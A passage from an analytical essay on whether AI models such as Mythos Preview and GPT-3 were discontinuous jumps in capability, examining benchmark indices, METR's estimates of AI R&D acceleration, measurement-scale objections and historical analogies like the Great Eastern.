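The public estimate also depends on which tests it includes. Mythos Preview's largest lead on any benchmark was ten months, on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software. It scored 93.9%, after nearly a year in which the top score had hardly risen. But OpenAI had found in February that at least 16.4% of the problems were faulty, often because the tests rejected correct repairs. To score 93.9%, the model must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, which suggests that it had seen some of the answers in training. Anthropic says that memorisation is not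 the main explanation. Replacing this benchmark with a more reliable one and adding a few others raised the estimated lead on the public index from one month to two.

Release dates affect all four estimates. The blog post dated other models from their public release but dated Mythos Preview from its announcement, when only selected organisations had access. Dating a model one month later shortens its lead by a month. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, set the next Anthropic record on the public index with 162.5 points, only about two weeks ahead of trend. The announcement date is better for judging how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and the public release date for judging what most people could use.

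### A step or a steeper slope

We can't tell from one new record whether a model that is early is a single step above an unchanged trend or the first sign of a faster one. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line through its earlier models, which had risen by about 13.6 points a year. When Anthropic instead let the slope change at one of its recent models, the result depended heavily on where it put the break. Progress became 1.9 times as fast with a break at Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times as fast with a break at Opus 4.6, though the second figure comes from two models released two months apart.

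Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement and scored only about 1 point above the old line. This is only weak evidence for a single step. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't set a record, and the calculation uses the trend in record scores. Mythos Preview also had little time to speed up work on Opus 4.7. Its score does show that the gain had not yet spread to Anthropic's other models.

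A step and a faster trend can also occur together, as they did with the first reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI's April 2026 study of that change couldn't settle the later question because it was published on the same day Opus 4.7 was released. Epoch also warned that several accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as its preferred pair of lines, though it did check that more frequent releases alone didn't explain the result. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on huge numbers of marked attempts. Other abilities may not have sped up as much.

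Scores from later models can help distinguish the two explanations. If there was a single step of 5.8 points and progress then continued at the old rate of 13.6 points a year, a model from October 2026 would still be 5.8 points above the old line. If there was no step but progress became 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, models would be about 6 points above the line by April 2026 and about 12 by October. The two explanations predict almost the same score for Mythos Preview, but their predictions differ by about 6 points half a year later.

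Much of the data from that period is secret. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and saw scores for unreleased models. They published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's news report on the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

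The evidence against a single step comes from the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the public models alone could still be read as one step at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards, but that the unreleased models ruled this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and agreed that a step alone doesn't fit, but found that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well.

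Whether Mythos Preview was a jump depends on which of those two fits is right. If progress became 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, the model was almost exactly on the new trend and its five-month lead disappears. If progress became 1.63 times as fast at a later date, part of that lead was a real jump. There are too few data points to tell which fit is right, but both include faster progress.

The size of the speed-up is less certain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how it analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts a developer 0.9 years, or about 11 months, ahead of the old trend. The lead would be about one month at 1.1 times, about five months at 1.4 times, and nearly two years at 2.9 times.

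METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case much of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which could make Anthropic's index the fairer measure.

Outsiders can't fully check the case. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. METR also tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the reasons for attributing most of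 it to AI were also removed. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the full report either.

The public index showed no speed-up over the summer. On 1 September the record was still Fable 5's 162.5 points from June, while the trend line had reached about 165. This gap isn't evidence of a slowdown, because the trend line keeps rising between records. But someone who followed only released models would have had no reason to think the pace of progress had doubled.

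### Order without distances

All these estimates assume that a point on an index means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) denies this in *General capability*, arguing that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, so statements about the size of a leap or the speed of progress have no firm meaning.

Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because psychologists construct the scale that way, not because anybody has measured equal amounts of intelligence. In the ECI, the logistic curve determines which steps are equal. On a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two.

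Using the same slightly different curve for every test would not change much, and Lewis calls that problem relatively minor. The deeper problem is the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should share one. Without this assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, and any stretching of the scale that keeps this order would fit the scores equally well. The index also has little data. It covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models were tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, whereas a test for people may have hundreds of questions with thousands of answers to each.

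This could affect the acceleration of 2024. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and many of them test the step-by-step reasoning that the new models were trained to do. Steady progress could then look faster because the tests had changed. Lewis thinks METR's time horizons may have a similar fault where the very short tasks give way to the longer ones. If so, their agreement with the ECI is not independent support.

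WeirdML, the measure that showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a gentler slope, as this explanation would predict. Another explanation, from Epoch AI, is that WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. Both explanations fit the result, and Lewis describes the evidence for the first as far from conclusive.

### What is left of the calculation

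Changing a scale's zero point or unit does not affect the result of the years-of-progress calculation, but stretching the scale unevenly does. In one row of the next table, an index rises by 14 points a year for two years, and a new model then immediately scores 7 points above the last record. The other two rows show the same models in the same order, on scales stretched or squeezed towards the top. The last column compares the new model's score with a straight line through the first and third scores.

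| Scale | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | New model | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0 | 14 | 28 | 35 | 6 |
| Stretched at the top | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5.66 | 13 |
| Squeezed at the top | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |

The answer ranges from 2 to 13 months, although the models haven't changed. But a researcher would notice that the scores in the second row double every year, and an exponential trend would again put the new model 6 months early. In the third row, each year's gain is half the previous one, and a curve of that shape would also give 6 months. AI Impacts uses only lines and exponentials, so its method would correct the second row but not the third.

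So when a distortion affects the whole record, it shows up in the past scores, and a suitable curve can allow for it. The calculation must still assume that the curve would have continued, as any forecast from a trend does. Lewis's objection is less damaging to the calculation than it first appears, because the calculation estimates a date, not an amount of intelligence.

A distortion that begins at the new model's own level is much worse, since no earlier score can reveal it. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is vulnerable to this because it depends heavily on new tests that few models had taken. If the true slope of such a test is twice the fitted slope, the capability gap is half as large as the fitted slope implies. If the entire lead came from tests with this error, it would shrink from seven months to three and a half.

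Some comparisons hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, whatever the distances between them. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the public ECI when it came out on 23 April, slightly above every estimate of Mythos Preview's score there, so another developer probably matched Mythos Preview's general capability within 16 days. GPT-5.5, released the same day, also finished AISI's 32-step network. When Epoch AI wrote in June, no model except Mythos Preview was known to have finished AISI's harder network.

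But they can't show whether Mythos Preview was early, because two developers may jump ahead of a trend at the same time. Epoch AI's cyber index suggests that to some extent they did. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay with a complaint similar to Lewis's, recommends following important milestones instead of reducing them to one number. This avoids false precision about distances, but the first completion of a simulated network is a single date, with no past rate to compare it with.

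## Whether leaving these abilities out hides real jumps

If the years-of-progress calculation can't judge an advance like the first completed attack on a simulated network, a count of discontinuities could miss some of the most important ones. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Some important abilities have no earlier scores when somebody first measures them.
2. The calculation gives no verdict on an advance with fewer than two earlier scores.
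3. New models sometimes jump on these abilities.
4. Therefore, a count of discontinuities misses some real jumps.

A similar argument appears in the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post that estimates how often technologies jump. The post called GPT-3 "maybe a discontinuity for language models". One commenter objected that GPT-3 was almost a textbook case of continuous progress by typical measures such as perplexity, since OpenAI had simply spent more to follow a known trend. Another answered that GPT-3 might be on trend in perplexity and still be a jump in reasoning, common sense or writing code, and that a jump on any "strategically significant" dimension matters.

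The commenter who made this argument agreed that GPT-3 was probably not a jump on any such dimension, because it continued the trend of the earlier GPT models, including the trend in investment. But the first commenter then said that the investment argument applied only to perplexity, and that GPT-3 could have been a jump on the other measures. The investment trend therefore did not justify ruling out a jump on every dimension.

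### Where the argument is weak

Some important abilities have no earlier scores, so the calculation can't judge them. Whole technologies are also left out for lack of data. AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps but had not examined, or had not finished examining, about fifty of them. It left many out because it had found no relevant data.

The claim that new models sometimes jump on these abilities is harder to support. The count leaves out an advance when earlier models have no scores for that ability. Without those scores, no one can show that the advance was a jump, so the claim needs other evidence.

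The LessWrong post covers 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, deliberately including those without good numbers, and rates each one mostly from its Wikipedia article. By this method, 19 had a discontinuity, 12 of them "big", and another 13 might have had one. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation replied that the group had studied eight of the 50. The post rated seven of those eight as plausibly big discontinuities, but AI Impacts had found discontinuities in only three.

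Either apparent jumps often turn out not to be real when measured, or the measurements missed some real jumps. The post leans towards the second explanation and suggests that AI Impacts' "robust" label excluded jumps with poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press arrived in Europe. Eight cases can't settle this, but they are a reason not to assume that every apparent jump is real.

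Finding more jumps also doesn't necessarily mean that jumps are more frequent. AI Impacts found a large and robust discontinuity in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32%. If it had found data on 12 more trends and four of them contained such a jump, the share would still be 32%. It would fall to 24% if none did and rise to 48% if all did. Leaving trends out makes jumps look too rare only if a larger share of the omitted trends contain one.

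### Measures that somebody made to jump

Counting a jump on any significant dimension gives every new model many chances to show one. Suppose that luck alone gives each of 20 unrelated measures a 5% chance of an apparent jump. The chance that at least one of them jumps is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Someone who searches a new model's results for a surprise will usually find one, especially if they can invent the measure after seeing them.

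AI Impacts excluded obscure measures that somebody could construct to contain a jump, and measures very far from anything people care about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. It also excluded close copies of measures already known to jump. For example, if explosive power per gram jumps, explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb probably jumps too. AI Impacts' conclusion in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that jumps of more than about ten years are rare applies only to "natural and desirable metrics".

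These exclusions make sense, but the excluded abilities still exist, and a new measure of them isn't necessarily contrived. Doing a new task after seeing a few examples is useful, and breaking into a company's network matters whether or not anyone tested for it last year.

The risk comes more from describing an ability too narrowly. "Finishing this 32-step network at least once in ten attempts" is much more specific than "attacking computer networks", and someone might choose the narrow description because a model had just met it. The rule against close copies also applies to GPT-3's sharp gains on several kinds of addition and subtraction, which are better counted as one advance in arithmetic than as several jumps.

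### Worse versions usually come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that doing something slightly worse is easier than doing it well, so somebody will usually manage the worse version first. The essay is about AI powerful enough to transform the economy, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary abilities. Astral Codex Ten presents it as common sense that anyone who can build a cool thing now could probably have built a slightly less cool one a little earlier. If so, a newly measured ability probably existed in weaker forms before anyone measured it, and it may have improved gradually.

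When people did test earlier models, they often found a weaker version of the ability. GPT-2 could answer many of CoQA's questions 15 months before GPT-3, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, completed most of the 32 steps of AISI's network in its best attempt.

But a large jump can still happen when a worse version already exists. Shipbuilders had been making slightly larger ships for two centuries when the *Great Eastern* appeared, with about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. Language models also grow in large steps. GPT-3 had ten times as many weights as the largest earlier model of its kind. Somebody could have trained a model of intermediate size first, but no developer had announced one.

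A worse version may also give very few people any warning. Another commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* doubted the value of calling progress continuous just because "some tiny niche of researchers" had watched a number rise. They asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the perspective of Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. This is a fair point about preparing for new technology, but it changes the question from whether progress jumped to whether people were surprised. Even a steady trend will surprise people who never saw it.

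### Jumps bought with money

If a developer gets a better model by spending much more, the jump is in the budget and not necessarily in the technology. The commenter who raised this about GPT-3 found the distinction useful because large jumps in investment are easier to rule out. As an extreme case, they imagined a secret American project that had run for five years and cost about $1 trillion, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. At the rate the computing power behind leading AI systems had been growing, a 10,000-fold increase would have taken slightly under four years, so even this project would fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

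The project's four-year lead is in computing power. An ability that depends only on computing power would also arrive about four years early, but its scores could still rise very steeply compared with its past scores, just as they can when perplexity falls smoothly.

It isn't clear that GPT-3 was on trend even in investment. The commenter who said it was on trend admitted not having looked into it deeply, and someone else pointed out that the largest model had grown tenfold in about four months. By size, GPT-3 arrived roughly eight months ahead of trend.

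AI Impacts counts jumps that money helped to produce. Its *Historic trends in ship size* attributes the *Great Eastern* to some combination of technical innovation and poor financial decisions. An early American venture with the ship took in only $120,000 of the $700,000 the company had expected. Whether to count such a jump depends on the purpose. A company that must protect its network needs to know when capable hacking models will arrive, whoever paid for them. A forecaster also needs to know the cause, because a spending spree may not happen again.

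### Benchmarks built for models to fail

The undercounting argument is about jumps that nobody records, but new benchmarks can also make steady progress look like a jump. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) writes that it and most other benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Such tasks keep a benchmark useful for longer. But if the developers guess right, scores will start near zero and rise quickly even when models improve steadily.

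In a hypothetical case, ten abilities each take two years to rise from 0% to 100%, and a new one starts rising every year. Except in the first and last years, two abilities are always rising at 50 points a year, so the average over all ten rises by 10 points a year. A developer who tests only the ability that is about to start rising will record 0% and then gains of 50 points a year. Every benchmark built this way will seem to show a sudden advance, even though the average is rising at a steady pace.

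Discarding the questions that a model gets right can create an apparent jump between models of equal ability. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering any question correctly, and the developer runs it once and keeps only the questions it got wrong. Its recorded score on those questions is 0%, but a new model of the same ability would score about 20%. Running the old model again on the final set would also give about 20%, which would reveal that the jump came from how the developer chose the questions.

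First successes on hard tasks are therefore weak evidence of a jump. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, 2026) reports a test of the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, yet METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's ability, so METR also relied on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, the model's developer.

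### The argument from the *Great Eastern*

AI Impacts lacked a record of the world's largest ships over time, but the Royal Navy's record limited how quickly their size could have grown. AI Impacts therefore judged the *Great Eastern* a very likely discontinuity.

Let W be the size of the largest ship in the world and N the size of the largest Royal Navy ship of the line, so that W is never smaller than N. Suppose the two were equal at some recent date, marked 1. Then for any earlier date, marked 0:

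W₁ − W₀ ≤ N₁ − N₀

The world record can't have risen by more than the navy's, because both ended at the same size and the world record started at least as high. For an exponential trend, the same argument works with the logarithms of the sizes. An upper limit on the past rate gives a minimum size for the jump, because a slower rate would put the new ship even further ahead of the trend.

The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons on an old scale of cargo capacity, while the *Duke of Wellington*, a record-breaking warship of 1852, measured 3,759. On the navy's exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* came 416 years early by cargo capacity and 407 years early by weight. On a hyperbola, the figures are only 11 and 13 years, but the hyperbola for cargo capacity rises to infinity in about 1869, so no ship of 1858 could have been more than 11 years ahead of it.

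The world's and the navy's size records were nearly equal when the *Great Eastern* appeared. The largest ship before it was the *Persia*, a mail steamer from about three years earlier that was only slightly bigger than the largest warships. Even a small gap weakens the argument a little, because the world record could have been growing slightly faster than the navy's. The 416-year figure implies that the navy's record was growing by about 0.4% a year. If that rate came from the previous fifty years and the *Persia* was 10% larger than any warship, the world record could have been growing at most 0.2 percentage points a year faster. The *Great Eastern* would still have been more than 250 years early.

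The argument requires a substitute record that is long enough to estimate a rate from, cannot exceed the missing record, and has recently come close to it.

GPT-3's few-shot scores have no such substitute for an earlier trend. Fine-tuned systems have longer records, but they scored higher on most tests than models working only from a prompt, and those higher scores don't show how fast prompted scores rose. If the best fine-tuned score rose from 60 to 65 in a year, the best prompted score could have risen from 50 to 55 or from 5 to 55 and stayed below it throughout.

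A score of zero can't be higher than the missing record, but on CoQA it was far below what GPT-2 had already reached, which was 55. The rise to that score could have been steep enough to put GPT-3 behind the trend.

Models with published weights might be a better substitute, because anyone can still test them and the best of them can't be better than the best model overall. Researchers could run the first GPT and its published successors on the scrambled words to measure how fast published models improved before 2020. But to use this rate as a limit on overall progress, they would also have to show that no unpublished model of the time was much better.

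### Tests for a real jump

Even without a trend to compare with or a substitute for one, researchers can check for the common ways an apparent jump misleads.

**Somebody named the ability beforehand.** Ideally, researchers choose the tasks and the scoring rule before they see the new model's results, so they can't search 20 measures for the one that jumped. CoQA meets this condition because OpenAI had reported GPT-2's score on it, without task-specific training, more than a year before GPT-3. The scrambled-word tasks don't, because OpenAI introduced them in the same paper as GPT-3's scores.

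**Testers gave earlier models the same conditions.** The best earlier model needs an equally good prompt and the same tools, token budget and number of attempts. Both models also need enough attempts to make luck an unlikely explanation. If two equally good models make ten attempts each and succeed three times in total, all three successes will be the new model's about 10% of the time. With thirty attempts each, the same success rates would give nine successes to none, and the chance of that split is about one in a thousand.

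If a score that gives partial credit also rises abruptly, all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain the jump. On AISI's 32-step network, counting completed steps instead of finished attacks puts Mythos Preview only slightly above a rough trend. The first finished attack still matters, since an attacker may need the last step, but the step count suggests that the skills behind it had been improving for some time.

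A model that has gained a general ability should also improve on other tests that require it, especially tests written by other people. If only one score jumps, the model may have seen the answers or learned a trick that works only on that test. GPT-3 got much better at removing stray punctuation from a word when it was given examples, but it almost never recovered a word spelled backwards, so "unscrambling words" is too broad a name for what it could do.

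A jump on one task with little support from others deserves caution. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. That information may well be sound, but outsiders can't check it as easily as a set of independent tests.

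Tasks in the same broad field are also not always closely related. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models processed images poorly. A lack of improvement on screen tasks would therefore be weak evidence against a jump in programming.

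How long other developers take to catch up can later give another clue to whether a jump was real. No ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length until 1899 or its gross tonnage until 1901. But the ship lost money, so part of that delay may only mean that nobody wanted another one. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's feat on the 32-step network within weeks, but two developers could still have made a jump at about the same time.

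### Recording low scores before the jump

The easiest way to avoid a missing trend is to start measuring an ability while models are still bad at it. Kinniment and colleagues at METR did this in their November 2026 update for several open-ended tasks that require judgement. Such tasks matter for automating AI research, where it is often hard to check whether someone has chosen a good question or a useful experiment.

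One task was to design new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a test could meet that bar without being useful to METR.

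If a model in 2027 designs tests that METR adopts, there will already be verdicts on that ability from two earlier dates, which is as many as AI Impacts' rule requires. But those verdicts, "clearly below" and "borderline above", aren't numerical, so they can't be used to calculate a yearly rate.

Researchers could score models by keeping the old designs and asking judges to compare them with new ones without knowing which model produced which. If one model's designs win 75% of comparisons with another's, the log-odds of winning are about 1.1. Chess ratings use game results in a similar way. These comparisons would distinguish weak models from one another even if every design fell below the passing threshold, and they would reduce the risk that judges' standards drift from year to year.

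In another of METR's tasks, models rated philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. This task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a Redwood Research test that METR (2026) had also used in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. According to Epoch AI, LMCA contains 1,461 arguments against 560 written positions in fields such as decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts rated the quality of each argument, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and theirs.

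LMCA avoids several of the problems that made GPT-3 hard to judge. It gives partial credit, so a model's score can improve slightly even if the model gets no rating exactly right. Researchers can run older models on the same arguments as long as those models remain available. The data set isn't public, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. LMCA's main weakness is that it has only 2,140 expert ratings. As a result, more than half of the arguments have a rating from just one expert, and a model could lose points by disagreeing with that expert's mistakes.

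Open-ended research is harder still to score. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which a model conducts its own research and writes a report. In June, METR had seen Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information on an open-ended research task. Notes like these help show which kinds of mistakes a later model has stopped making, even without a score to plot.

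Recording failures in advance can be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that for 50 new tasks that take people 32 hours each, two human attempts per task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. Open-ended tasks also need skilled judges each time a new model comes out.

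Detecting a jump also requires a record that goes back far enough. METR's comparison on designing tests covers only about a year. Epoch AI had a similar amount of earlier data for WeirdML and warned that it gave little power to detect a change. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.
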